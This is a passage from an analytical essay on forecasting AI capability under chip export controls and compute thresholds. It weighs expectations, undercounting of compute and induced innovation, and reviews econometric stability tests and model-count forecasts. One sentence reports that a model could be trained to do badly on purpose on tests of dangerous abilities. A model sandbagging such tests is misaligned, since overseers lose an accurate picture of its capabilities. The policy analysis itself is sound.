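Scarcity may encourage this kind of learning, since a laboratory short of chips has more to gain from computation that others have already done. If so, the chip controls would have helped cause the higher score. But the saving in compute would depend on competitors continuing to train larger models and on the laboratory being able to obtain their answers, whereas a better training algorithm would keep working without either.

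## Telling the three mechanisms apart

When a laboratory scores better than expected from its known compute, it may have better methods, hidden compute, or more researchers and data than usual. The score alone isn't enough to tell which. A forecaster can also look for evidence of when the effect began, whom it affected and what remained after the rule ended, since the three mechanisms differ in these ways.

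### What each mechanism predicts

| | Lucas critique | Gaming (Goodhart's law) | Induced innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it begins | As soon as people expect the rule, often before it takes effect | About when the limit takes effect | After the input becomes scarce, growing over several years |
| Who responds | Everyone who expects the rule to affect them | Developers whose planned runs fall just above the limit | Laboratories short of the input |
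| After repeal | Plans revert, unless people expect the rule to return | The count rises to match actual compute | The better methods remain |
| Unrestricted laboratories | Respond only if they expect a rule of their own | No change | Adopt the methods once they learn of them |

The column for Goodhart's law covers only gaming, because errors from noisy estimates or from extending a trend too far don't depend on the date of any rule.

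Timing is the least reliable of these signs, because companies start large projects in advance. Nvidia was selling a redesigned chip about a month after the first American limits, so it had presumably begun the redesign before BIS published them. A laboratory that expects a chip shortage in two years may likewise start looking for efficient methods now. An early response shows that someone expected the rule, but a forecaster still has to find out whether the response changed X, the count or E.

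What happens after repeal is more informative, as long as people believe the repeal will last. A laboratory that expects chip controls to return next year will keep planning around them.

### A shortfall of 5 points

Suppose b is 10 and c is 5, and before a restriction X always rose in proportion to K while E stayed constant. A line fitted to compute alone then has a slope of 15, as in the earlier example of an export control. After the restriction, one laboratory's counted compute is a tenth of its trend, the amount it would have had if the old pattern had continued. The line predicts a score 15 points below trend, but the laboratory scores only 5 points below.

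Each row of this table accounts for the score exactly. All the quantities are relative to trend.

| Explanation | Actual compute (K) | Efficiency (E) | Other inputs (X) | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra inputs | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | −10 + 5 = −5 |
| Hidden compute | 0.46 | 1 | 0.46 | −3.3 − 1.7 = −5 |
| Better methods | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 | 0 − 5 = −5 |

If the explanation is extra inputs, the laboratory has lost nine-tenths of its compute but has ten times the usual researchers and data. If it is hidden compute, the laboratory has 46% of its trend compute, with 78% of that uncounted. Its other inputs have shrunk in the usual proportion, so it lies exactly on the old line when plotted at its true K. If it is better methods, a tenfold gain in efficiency has made up for all the lost compute, and the remaining 5-point loss comes from cutting staff and data to a tenth.

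The explanations imply very different values of X. If X consisted only of researchers and the trend predicted 1,000, the laboratory would have 10,000 under the first explanation, 460 under hidden compute and 100 under better methods. Even a rough headcount would rule out at least one of them. A forecaster might doubt the two extreme cases even without a headcount, because few laboratories could hire ten times the usual staff, and a tenfold efficiency gain equals about two years of ordinary progress if efficiency normally triples each year.

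Smaller changes can also combine to give the same score. If the laboratory has 16% of its trend compute, doubled its efficiency and kept its other inputs at trend, it again scores 5 points below. The score and the count give the forecaster one equation with three unknowns.

### After the restriction ends

Now suppose the government lifts the restriction. The laboratory buys enough chips to bring its compute back to trend, and later adjusts its staff and data to their old proportion to compute.

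| Explanation | Before repeal | Compute back at trend | Other inputs back at trend too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra inputs | −5 | +5 | 0 |
| Hidden compute | −5 | −1.7 | 0 |
| Better methods | −5 | +5 | +10 |

If the laboratory was hiding compute, its counted compute should rise first, because it no longer has a reason to hide any. The count can jump from 10% to 46% of trend without any change in the laboratory's score.

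The other two explanations still look alike in the first few months after the new chips arrive, because both put the laboratory 5 points above trend. The results differ only once it adjusts its other inputs. A laboratory with ten times the usual staff lets some go, or stops hiring until the trend catches up, and loses its 5-point lead. A laboratory with a tenth of the usual staff hires more and gains another 5 points, ending 10 points above the old trend because it still has the methods it developed during the shortage.

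The 10-point gain is relative to the trend from before the restriction. If other laboratories have adopted the same methods, their scores have risen by 10 points too, and the laboratory has no lead over them. The forecaster also has to subtract the efficiency gains that would have happened without the restriction. The example leaves these out by holding E constant.

### Event studies

An event study can show whether people responded before a rule took effect. Researchers choose a base year before the rule, then compare firms exposed to it with similar unexposed firms in every other year:

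effect in a given year = (exposed firms' change since the base year) − (unexposed firms' change since the base year)

If laboratories exposed to a rule order more chips than other laboratories in the year before it, they probably expected the rule. If the difference stays near zero until the rule and then grows for several years, a slower process such as research is a more likely cause.

Liu and colleagues used this method in their study of the 2007 American export controls on China. BIS finished the rule in June 2007 but had disclosed a draft in July 2006, and the study uses 2006 as its base year. Chinese firms therefore had almost half the base year to prepare. If the exposed firms had already increased their research during those months, the study would understate the increase.

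Both groups of firms had reason to prepare, though, because the draft also covered the goods that the comparison firms imported. BIS dropped those goods only later. If both groups stockpiled goods or started new research in late 2006, comparing them cancels out those effects. The study is therefore well suited to measuring the effects of losing the goods, but not the effects of expecting to lose them. Measuring the effects of expectations would require a third group of firms, whose imports were never in the draft.

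The exposed group was also not fully restricted. Liu and colleagues had to match the American control list to customs categories, which brought in some goods that BIS had not controlled, and a few Chinese firms had advance approval to keep buying. Studies of AI laboratories would have a similar problem, and would underestimate the effect of scarcity, if they classed a company as restricted when it was renting abroad all the chips it needed.

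The AI Diffusion Rule may be a purer test of expectations, because BIS abandoned it just before companies had to comply. For about four months in early 2025, companies in many countries could expect a limit on their chip purchases. If they bought more than similar companies in exempt countries, it would be hard to attribute the difference to a shortage caused by the rule.

The first chip controls are a worse case for an event study because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after they took effect in October 2022. The release gave laboratories everywhere a new reason to hire researchers and buy chips. An event study could remove the effect of ChatGPT only if that effect was the same in China as elsewhere.

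### Bunching at a threshold

French labour law imposes extra duties on firms with 50 or more employees, much as a compute threshold imposes duties on developers of large models. Many French firms stay just below 50. *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) estimates the cost of these laws from data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007. It adds the duties to a model of firm size that Robert Lucas published in 1978, separately from his critique, and uses the model to compare the actual distribution of firms with the one that would exist without the duties.

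They found that the duties cost firms the same as a 2.3% tax on labour. The economy lost 3.4% of GDP. French wages adjust only partly, and if they adjusted freely, the loss would be 1.3%.

Researchers could look for similar avoidance among AI models by sorting them into bins by training compute, with each bin starting at about 1.26 times the compute of the one before. If most bins near a threshold of 10^26 FLOP held about 10 models but the bin just below it held 18, that would be 8 more than expected. Chance would usually change a count of 10 by only about 3.

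Researchers can also use the extra 8 models to estimate how much compute developers will give up to avoid the duties. At 10 models per bin, 8 models would normally fill 0.8 of a bin, or 0.08 orders of magnitude, so developers who planned runs of up to about 1.2 times the threshold seem to have moved below it. But with a fifth as many models, researchers would expect 2 in the bin and find 3 or 4, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

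Such a pile-up shows that the threshold affected developers, but it doesn't prove that they gamed the count. A French firm can stay at 49 employees by hiring fewer people or by reporting fewer than it has. A developer can likewise stay under the threshold by training a smaller model or by leaving part of a larger run out of the count, and only the second makes the count wrong.

Scores could in principle separate these cases, since an undercounted model should score higher than an honestly counted model with the same reported compute. But if a developer reports a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP as 10^26, the difference is only 0.8 points when b is 10 and other inputs are equal. If scores vary by 4 points for other reasons, researchers would need about 100 undercounted models to detect it reliably. An auditor with access to the training logs could determine whether a particular model was undercounted.

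### When the comparison group learns the same methods

To estimate induced innovation, researchers would compare efficiency (E) at laboratories with and without enough chips. Suppose ordinary progress triples E in a year, and scarcity leads restricted laboratories to find methods that multiply it by a further 1.5, for a total gain of 4.5-fold. If unrestricted laboratories gain only the ordinary threefold, dividing 4.5 by 3 gives the correct induced gain of 1.5.

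But AI researchers often publish their methods. If unrestricted laboratories adopt half the gain, measured in logarithms, their efficiency rises 3.7-fold and the comparison gives 1.2. If they adopt all of it, the comparison shows no effect, even though scarcity has raised efficiency everywhere 1.5-fold. DeepSeek described its methods in detail, so anyone comparing it with American laboratories a year later would have this problem.

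The dates when each laboratory adopted a method would help. If restricted laboratories used it first and others followed after those laboratories published it, the delay would be consistent with scarcity as the cause. The delay would not prove this, because some laboratory has to be first, and new methods often come from laboratories with no shortage, as mixture of experts did at Google.

### Tests of parameter stability

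Econometricians have a more general test of whether a relationship survives a change in policy. It is based on "super exogeneity", which Robert Engle, David Hendry and Jean-François Richard defined in *Exogeneity* (1983). A variable is super exogenous if a forecaster can estimate its effect without modelling how its values came about, and if that effect stays the same when policy changes how those values come about. Compute would need this property for the fitted line to remain reliable under export controls.

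*An Automatic Test of Super Exogeneity* (Hendry and Santos, 2010) lists three ways super exogeneity can fail. The fitted coefficient may drift even though the true effect is constant. The coefficient may never have measured the true effect, just as the slope of 15 never measured the true effect of compute alone. Or the true effect may itself change with policy.

A typical test uses two equations. For AI, one would describe how a laboratory's compute changes over time, and the other would predict its score from compute. Researchers look for dates when the first equation clearly breaks, as it should when a control cuts off chips, and check whether the second breaks too. If the second holds, the relationship between compute and score has survived that change. Hansen, another econometrician, notes that stability within the sample is necessary for super exogeneity. It isn't sufficient, since a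 relationship may look stable only because nothing has disturbed it yet.

In the example of the 5-point shortfall, a line fitted to counted compute underpredicts the laboratory's score by 10 points under all three explanations. To tell the explanations apart, the forecaster has to repeat the test with better data. The table shows how far the score exceeds the prediction each time.

| Data used for the prediction | Extra inputs | Hidden compute | Better methods |
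|---|---|---|---|
| Counted compute | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Actual compute | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Actual compute and other inputs | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The forecaster attributes whatever remains after both corrections to E, so any mistake in the earlier steps changes the estimate of efficiency. The last row also requires separate values for b and c, but the old data give only their sum, 15. Suppose the forecaster guesses that b is 12 and c is 3, and the true explanation is extra inputs. The predicted score is then 9 points below trend, and the actual score is 4 points above the prediction. The forecaster would wrongly conclude that the laboratory had slightly more than doubled its efficiency.

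### What the tests found in economics

Economists have applied stability tests to the Lucas critique for decades and have mostly found little evidence for it. In *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, Ericsson and Irons (1995) collected every article in a large citation index that cited Lucas's 1976 paper, and reported "virtually no evidence" supporting the critique empirically. They also tested British money demand, the subject of Goodhart's original remark, and presented the result as a refutation of the critique. According to *Reacting to the Lucas Critique*, by Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, many Keynesian economists of the 1970s and 1980s had already rejected the critique on practical grounds.

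This evidence counts against the critique only if the tests would have detected a real break. Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, checked this by simulating economies in which he knew the critique was true. In these economies, people look ahead and the central bank changes its interest-rate rule halfway through. He based the changes on estimates of how American policy had shifted and simulated 5,000 samples of 240 quarters for each combination of model and policy change.

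Rudebusch then fitted simple equations that ignored expectations and applied the Chow test, which compares the errors of a single equation for the whole period with those of separate equations for each half. If splitting the period reduces the errors by more than chance would, the relationship has probably changed. He set the test to give a false alarm in 5% of samples where the relationship had not changed.

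In samples with a real break, the test typically detected it only about 6% of the time. The highest rate for any combination was 15.8%, which rose to 45.4% when Rudebusch made the model economy about twice as sensitive to interest rates.

A compact version of the critique in Marcellino and Salmon (2002), in *Robust Decision Theory and the Lucas Critique*, helps explain how a real change can be so hard to see. Suppose people respond with strength γ to the policy they expect next year, and a share λ of this year's policy carries over. An economist who fits their behaviour to this year's policy will find a coefficient of

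θ = γ·λ

If γ is 0.5 and λ falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the coefficient falls only from 0.45 to 0.40, a change that no test could reliably detect with a margin of error of 0.1. If λ falls to 0.1 instead, the coefficient drops to 0.05 and the break is obvious.

Rudebusch concluded that the critique is correct in theory but made little practical difference for the policy changes he studied. He argued that the changes in the coefficients really were small and that the test wasn't simply too weak to detect them, since similar tests had found breaks in the central bank's own rule and in several other economic models, including some designed to be immune to the critique. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999) complained that economists had worked hard to build models immune to the critique but had done little to test whether it mattered.

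His reply is convincing for forecasts of inflation and output, where a change too small to detect may also be too small to matter. It helps less in judging whether expectations affect behaviour, because people in his simulations did respond to expected policy and the test usually missed it. He also assumed that each change of rule came as a surprise and that everyone understood it immediately. His results therefore do not cover responses before a rule, which are the clearest sign of expectations in the chip trade.

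### Why economists dispute the weak results

Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, blame the Chow test, which assumes that an equation's random errors are equally large before and after the policy change. But when the Federal Reserve began to fight inflation harder around 1980, the economy also became steadier. In their simulations of that change, the typical error fell by half for output and by more than half for inflation.

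The ordinary test detected the simulated break in 3% of samples for output and 9% for inflation. A version corrected for the change in errors detected it in 17% and 45%, respectively. With about twice as many observations, the corrected test detected the inflation break in 78% of samples but did no better for output.

Lubik and Surico then tested American data from 1960 to 2005. The ordinary test found no break in the equations for output and inflation, but their corrected test found a break in the output equation in 1983 and in the inflation equation in 1981, soon after the change in policy. This is evidence for the critique, though other things could have changed the economy at about the same time.

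The improvement also depends partly on how they modelled policy in the 1970s. They assumed that the Federal Reserve had responded so weakly to inflation that self-fulfilling expectations became possible. When they simulated a milder change, the corrected test detected breaks in only 16% of samples for output and 23% for inflation.

Hendry and Santos also found that stability tests are good at detecting shifts in the average level of a variable but poor at detecting other changes. In one simulation, they drastically changed every coefficient in a small model while keeping the long-run averages the same, and the Chow test detected the change less than 15% of the time. When they changed only the intercepts, and by much smaller amounts, the test nearly always detected the change, even if it lasted for a single period.

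A forecaster studying chip controls could have the same problem. Suppose the slope for restricted laboratories falls from 15 to 10, but their average score stays on the old line. A laboratory with about three times the group's average compute then scores 2.5 points below the old line, and one with a third of the average scores 2.5 points above it. These errors cancel out across the group, so a forecaster who checked only the average would miss the change in slope.

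Marcellino and Salmon also doubt that a stable relationship means expectations don't matter. Like Sims, they point out that people may have already allowed for possible policy changes. They add that people may prefer a decision rule that works tolerably under many policies to one that is ideal under a single policy. A laboratory that writes its software to run on both Nvidia and Huawei chips may hardly change its plans when a new export rule appears, because it expected one.

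### Few models and secret figures

Rudebusch's test usually failed even with 240 quarters of data. The chip controls are four years old, and the leading laboratories release only a few frontier models a year, but a very large effect would still be visible. In the shortfall example, the laboratory is 10 points above the old line, which would stand out even if scores usually varied by 4 points.

Plausible effects are smaller. A factor of 1.6 in efficiency, like the unexplained part in the earlier example of a laboratory that closed a gap in ten months, corresponds to 2 points. Researchers would need about 32 restricted and 32 unrestricted models to detect it reliably with a variation of 4 points. In practice they would need more, because models from the same laboratory share staff, data and methods and so are not independent.

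There are more small models than frontier models, and researchers can train some themselves. But small models don't show what happens at the frontier if, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, the most important methods help mainly in large training runs.

Most leading laboratories also keep their training compute secret, and outside estimates are least reliable where gaming is most likely. A developer that moves computation outside a legal definition won't advertise it, and a laboratory using smuggled chips has a strong reason to hide them. Outsiders can check open models more easily, using the models' size and any traces of the chips used, such as Blackwell chips.

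Inputs other than compute are even harder to measure. Outsiders can count the names on a paper, but they can't easily learn how much a laboratory spent on data or how many of its engineers worked on a given model. Without those figures, a forecaster who can correct the compute count can find hidden compute but can't separate the effect of extra inputs from that of better methods.

### The two passages from the start

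The extra savings that Dean Ball attributed to compute thresholds should appear only among developers planning runs slightly above a threshold. The startups and academics he mentions mostly work far below any threshold, so their savings aren't evidence of this effect. The Chinese companies he mentions were short of chips, so any extra savings they made are better evidence of induced innovation.

Repealing a threshold could show whether the compute savings it prompted were real. Developers went about eight months without an American threshold between the end of Biden's executive order and the signing of SB 53. If they had been hiding compute to stay below 10^26 operations, their counts should have risen then, whereas developers who had found better methods would have kept using them. But too few developers were training models of that size to make the test useful, and some may have expected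 a state law to follow.

The online commenter's cap on FLOP belongs in the table's column for induced innovation. Efficiency should improve most at capped laboratories, and the gains should spread to others and outlast the cap. If the cap ended, the capped laboratories would have both their new methods and more compute, and could score higher than if the cap had never existed, as in the better-methods case above.

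### When the mechanisms work together

A developer may respond in several ways at once, and one response can make another easier. Suppose a developer plans a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the threshold is 10^26. To get below it by undercounting, the developer would have to leave out two-thirds of the run. If a better method halves the compute needed, the run shrinks to 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and the developer has to leave out only a third. Better methods can therefore make undercounting more attractive to developers who were previously too far above the threshold to try it.

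Access to hidden chips can also weaken induced innovation, because a laboratory that can smuggle or rent enough chips has less need to save compute. However, the extra chips also let it run more experiments.

Gaming can also change expectations. If officials believe a falsely low compute figure, they may conclude that export controls have failed and consider tightening or dropping them. Chip buyers who expect either decision will change their orders, for the reasons Lucas gave, even though the figure was wrong.

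Sometimes no calculation can divide a gain between two mechanisms. Suppose a laboratory stockpiles chips because it expects controls, and later uses them for experiments that double its efficiency. It would not have looked for the new method without the controls and could not have tested it without the stockpile. The equation correctly records a doubling of E, worth 3 points, but does not divide those points between the expectation and the shortage.

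## How each mechanism should change a forecast

Once a forecaster has some idea why a laboratory's score lies off the fitted line, they should revise the forecast, and which part to change depends on the mechanism. The examples below use y = a + b·log10(E·K) + c·log10(X), again with b = 10 and c = 5.

### Forecasting under stated policy paths

If expectations are responsible, the forecaster can't simply extend K and X along their old trends. Both become results of a decision rule:

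y = a + b·log10(E·K(p, q)) + c·log10(X(p, q))

Here p is the policy in force and q is the policy the laboratory expects while its investments pay off. A forecast needs a stated path for p and an assumption about q.

For example, a control might cut a laboratory's compute to a tenth of trend. If the laboratory expects the control to last, it spends its unused chip budget on doubling X. If it expects the control to end early, it saves the money and buys enough chips to reach twice its trend compute once the control ends. The table gives the score a year later, relative to trend.

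| | Control continues | Control ends |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory expected it to continue | −8.5 | +1.5 |
| Laboratory expected it to end | −10 | +3 |

A forecaster using the old slope of 15 would predict −15 if they assumed compute at a tenth of trend and 0 if they assumed it was back at trend, and both predictions are too low.

A separate forecast for each path, with that path's probability, is more useful than an average over the paths. If the control has a 70% chance of continuing, the average for a laboratory that expected it to continue is −5.5, which is 3 points from one outcome and 7 from the other.

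A forecast can treat the expected length of a rule as a cut-off. If hiring extra researchers pays off only when the rule lasts more than 18 months, a laboratory that expects it to last three years will hire, and one that expects a year will not. The forecaster then has to guess how many laboratories expect the rule to outlast the cut-off. The length of their chip-rental contracts is a useful clue, since few companies sign for three years when they expect better chips after one.

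Companies can also move a release because of when they expect rules to begin, without changing the model. The AI Act exempts "high-risk" systems already on the market before its rules for them begin, unless someone substantially modifies them. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) quotes a member of the European Parliament who thinks this rewards companies for releasing the riskiest systems early. The high-risk rules don't depend on compute, and the duties for the largest general-purpose models kept their original dates, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). But forecasters should expect companies to move some releases from 2028 to 2027.

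### Repairing or replacing the count

For gaming, the forecaster has to put the missing operations back. If C is counted compute and h is the share of the run that the count leaves out, then

y = a + b·log10(E·C/(1 − h)) + c·log10(X)

A hidden share of 60% corresponds to 4 points. Nobody publishes the hidden share, h, so the forecaster needs another measure that a developer can't lower at the same time as compute. Casper and colleagues recommend separate legal triggers for spending and compute, because a developer that saves compute by paying for human-written data spends more.

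The two measures can also be checked against each other. If a developer reports a run of 7 × 10^25 FLOP and a computing bill of $200 million, then at $2 per chip-hour it paid for 100 million hours. An H100 running at 40% of its rated speed performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations in an hour, so the bill would cover 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, twice the reported figure. The developer may have spent the other half on experiments and discarded versions, so the gap is a reason to ask for an itemized account, which Casper and colleagues would also require. They also suggest making a developer count any component that it released openly itself within, say, the previous six months. Otherwise it could publish a half-trained model and then count it as a free download.

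Inferring missing compute figures from benchmark scores is common, but it makes a forecast worse. Epoch AI sometimes does this when a developer publishes too little to calculate its compute. In tests on models with known compute, the inferred figure was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, an unusually efficient model, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, but the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. If b is 10, that error attributes 6.6 points to extra compute when they came from efficiency. Fitting scores against compute inferred from scores is also circular, since such models will lie near the line whatever their developers did. Epoch declined to use the method for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro because progress in algorithms would have made the estimate too high.

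Developers can also move computation from training to inference. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews existing thresholds and finds none that attaches a duty to inference, although models trained below a threshold are known to be able to reach frontier performance by using more compute per answer. A forecaster can add a term d·log10(I), where I is the compute used for each answer. If d is 5, a developer that halves its training compute loses 3 points and can regain them by using four times as much compute per answer. The added cost can be small for a model with few users but prohibitive for one with hundreds of millions.

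Direct tests of capability don't rely on a compute count, but a developer can game them too. Pistillo and colleagues point out that a developer could train a model to do badly on purpose on tests of dangerous abilities. Scores also shift with the wording of prompts, and no test can prove that a model lacks an ability. Results come only after the model has been trained, too late to forecast what that training will produce. Tests are therefore most useful for checking y on existing models, alongside an estimate of K from the hardware.

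### Letting scarcity speed up efficiency, with a lag

For induced innovation, the forecaster lets the yearly growth of efficiency depend on an earlier shortage:

yearly growth of log10(E) = g + f·s(t − L)

Here g is ordinary growth, s is the compute shortfall in orders of magnitude, L is the lag in years and f is the strength of the response. For laboratories with enough chips, the extra term is r·f·s(t − L − D), where r is the share of the gain they adopt and D is the further delay before they adopt it.

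The table uses invented values to show how many points scarcity adds to ordinary progress. In this example, a control cuts compute to a tenth of trend at the start of year 1, so s is 1. We set f to 0.1 and the lag to two years, and assume that other laboratories adopt half the gain a year later.

| End of year | Restricted laboratory | Other laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
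| 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 |

After five years, the restricted laboratory has recovered 3 of the 10 points it lost when it lost its chips. If the control then ends, the extra growth fades, but the laboratory keeps the methods it developed.

Choosing f is the hard part, because the comparisons between DeepSeek-V3 and American models left an unexplained gain of anywhere from nothing to a little more than twofold, or 0 to 3 points, and some of that may have other causes. If new methods need large experiments, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, f could be negative. A lag of about two years would fit the British cotton patents, which peaked in 1863 after a blockade that began in 1861, but the lag may be shorter for AI because engineers can test a training method faster than a foundry can build a cotton gin. It seems best to publish two forecasts, one with f at zero and one with f set to give the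 full 3 points.

### What a wrong diagnosis costs

In the earlier example, the laboratory's counted compute was a tenth of trend, but its score was only 5 points below trend. Any one of three explanations fitted this result exactly: ten times the usual staff and data, hidden compute that brought the true figure to 46% of trend, or a tenfold gain in efficiency.

If the error comes from extra staff and data, which the laboratory acquired because it expected the control to last, a government that audited every chip would find the same tenth. The old line would still predict a score 15 points below trend. The audit would take months and cost money without reducing the 10-point error.

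If a laboratory is using hidden chips but the forecaster credits better methods, the error stays invisible until enforcement improves. Suppose inspectors then cut off the hidden chips, and the laboratory keeps its staff and data at 46% of trend. Its score falls to 11.7 points below trend. The forecaster expected the better methods to survive and still predicts 5 points below, which overstates capability by 6.7 points. The error grows if the forecaster also expected the supposed gain in methods to continue at the same rate. A tenfold gain over two years would add 5 points a year to the forecast, so two years after the crackdown it would be nearly 17 points too high.

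The opposite mistake, attributing a laboratory's score to smuggled chips when it came from better methods, matters more to officials than to forecasters. Closing the suspected smuggling routes will not lower the score, because no chips were coming through them. Officials who expected it to fall may conclude that they missed some chips and tighten the controls further.

### Refitting after a break

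A forecaster could keep adjusting the line without diagnosing what went wrong. Lucas noticed in 1976 that economic forecasters did this, long before anyone explained why it worked. The British econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry explained it in *Forecasting Economic Time Series* (1998) and related work, arguing that most large forecasting failures come from a shift in an average level that the model treats as fixed. After such a shift, a detailed model keeps predicting a return to the old level, while a crude one that starts from the latest figure does not.

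Rolling re-estimation fits the equation only to recent data, dropping the oldest observation whenever a new one arrives. Intercept correction keeps the old equation but adds its latest error to the next forecast. The table shows each method's errors (actual score minus forecast) for a laboratory whose models score 10 points above the old line while a control is in force and return to the line as soon as it ends. In this example, rolling re-estimation adjusts only the level of the line, using the last four models.

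| Model | Old line | Rolling, last four models | Intercept correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last before the control | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First under the control | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Second | 10 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Third | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Fourth | 10 | 2.5 | 0 |
| First after repeal | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Second after repeal | 0 | −7.5 | 0 |

Both methods gradually adjust to the control without any information about its cause. But they can't predict a break before it happens, so they miss the first model after repeal by as much as they missed the first one under the control.

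Intercept correction can also make a forecast worse. If scores vary randomly by 4 points, adding the last model's error to the next forecast also adds that model's random variation, which raises the typical miss from 4 to 5.7 points when nothing has changed. The correction is worth making only if the level has shifted by more than 4 points. Averaging the last four errors lowers the typical miss to 4.5 points, but the forecast adjusts more slowly to a shift.

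If no rule is about to change, a simple forecast will usually be more accurate than a structural one over the next few models. A structural forecast needs values for b, c and q, and errors in those values can easily outweigh the accuracy it gains. It does better when a known change is close. If a forecaster knows that a control starts next month, and can predict its 10-point effect to within about 6 points, the typical miss on the first model is 7.2 points, against 11.0 for averaging the last four errors and 11.5 for intercept correction. Comparing two policies that nobody has tried also requires a structural forecast, even a poor one, because there are no data under either policy for refitting a simple one.

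### A forecast of how many models will cross the threshold

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models will have used more than 10^25 FLOP of training compute by the end of 2028 (90% confidence interval). They forecast only K, so their estimate doesn't depend on b or c, but all three mechanisms could still change it.

The method starts from the total compute available for AI. Kumar and Manning combined two growth rates, 6.3-fold a year from past training runs and 3.4-fold from another researcher's projection. They gave the slower rate three times the weight, which produced a central rate of about 4.1-fold a year. They assumed that 40% of this compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The largest model takes between 5% and 50% of each year's training compute. The rest is divided among the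 other models according to a pattern from 2017 to 2023, in which models ten times as large received about ten times as much compute in total. The program then draws models of random size until it has used up the compute, and repeats this 1,000 times.

| By the end of | Above 10^25 FLOP: median (90% interval) | Above 10^26 FLOP: median (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
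| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Kumar and Manning take confidence from a check in which every actual count for 2020 to 2023 fell inside their interval. But they had fitted the model to those years, so the check shows only that it can reproduce the data used to fit it. Their median for the end of 2024 was 23 models, against 24 known ones. This is better evidence, though they set the size of that year's largest model from the data. The result is also sensitive to how much compute goes to smaller models. Giving them more, as one of the alternative settings does, raises the 2028 median from 165 to 359.

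Their medians follow a simple pattern. About 15 models a year fall within a factor of ten of the largest, and each further factor of ten contains about as many, so

new models above a threshold in a year ≈ 15 × log10(largest run / threshold)

If the largest training run in 2026 uses about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP, the approximation gives 32 new models above 10^25 FLOP, which matches the rise in the total from 45 to 77. The approximation also makes the effect of each mechanism easy to see.

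Gaming would barely lower the official count unless developers could hide much of a training run's compute. Only about one model a year falls between 1.0 and 1.2 times the threshold, so if every developer in that range got below it, the 2028 total would drop by about 5. If developers could hide two-thirds of a run's compute, every model up to three times the threshold could go uncounted. That would be 7 models a year, or nearly 30 over the four years.

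Expectations would mostly shift model releases between years. A developer that brings a release forward from January 2028 to December 2027 raises the 2027 count but does not change the 2028 total. Kumar and Manning mention a more lasting effect, that rules might make companies less willing to release covered models at all, but they do not model it. Regulators can also abandon the policy. Kumar and Manning took the 10^26 threshold from the AI Diffusion Rule, and a few weeks after their paper appeared, BIS said it would not enforce that rule. The column for 10^26 is still useful because California and New York chose the same number.

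Induced innovation could leave the count unchanged. If developers use the compute they save to train larger models, as Kumar and Manning's fixed total of compute implies, K doesn't fall. If they instead trained equally capable models with half the compute, about 4 or 5 fewer would cross the threshold each year. Induced innovation has a larger effect on how well the count tracks capability. With efficiency tripling each year, a model trained with 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP in late 2028 would match one trained with 10^25 in late 2025, but a count of models above 10^25 would exclude it.

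### The count since April 2025

By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, plus 22 that it thought were below that threshold but could not rule out. Steady growth from 24 models at the end of 2024 to the predicted 45 a year later would have put the count at 34 or 35 by then, so the forecast was on course. The match is less certain than these counts suggest, because Epoch included several of the 33 based only on their benchmark scores or their developers' resources, and Meta was still training one of them.

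No comparable count for late 2026 seems to exist. The AI Act requires the European Commission to publish an up-to-date list of general-purpose models with systemic risk, but the Commission does not appear to have done so. Such a list would cover only models on the European market and depend on providers' own compute counts. Comparing it with an outside estimate could therefore both test the forecast and reveal undercounting.

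Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives some reassurance. It predicts about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's 24, even though it starts from investment in the largest training run and they start from total compute. But both forecasts draw on the same database, and Epoch's less likely scenarios range from about 10 to about 80 models. Epoch also counts a base model and everything trained from it as one model, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1 count once.

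Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Kumar and Manning need a figure for all the compute in use for AI, not just new chips, but if sales keep growing at that rate, the total will eventually grow at about the same rate. Their slower source assumed that chip capacity would grow 2.25-fold a year and that the share of it used for AI would grow 1.5-fold a year. The first assumption looks about right, but the second is doubtful because the share can't rise forever. If the share did not rise at all and compute grew 2.5-fold a year from the end of 2024, the approximation would give about 130 models by the end of 2028, which is well below 165 but inside the interval.

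The split of compute between training and use may also be changing. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed an estimate that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Companies might respond by moving chips from training to serving customers. If the training share in 2026 were 20% instead of 40%, about 4 or 5 fewer models would cross the threshold that year.

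### Updating thresholds or dropping them

On any of these forecasts, a fixed threshold will cover many more models each year. Pistillo and colleagues want to keep thresholds as a first filter and review them at set intervals. They cite a survey in which American agencies were more likely to review a rule when the law named a clear interval. Casper and colleagues suggest updates every three or six months. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the AI Act has no automatic formula for updating its threshold.

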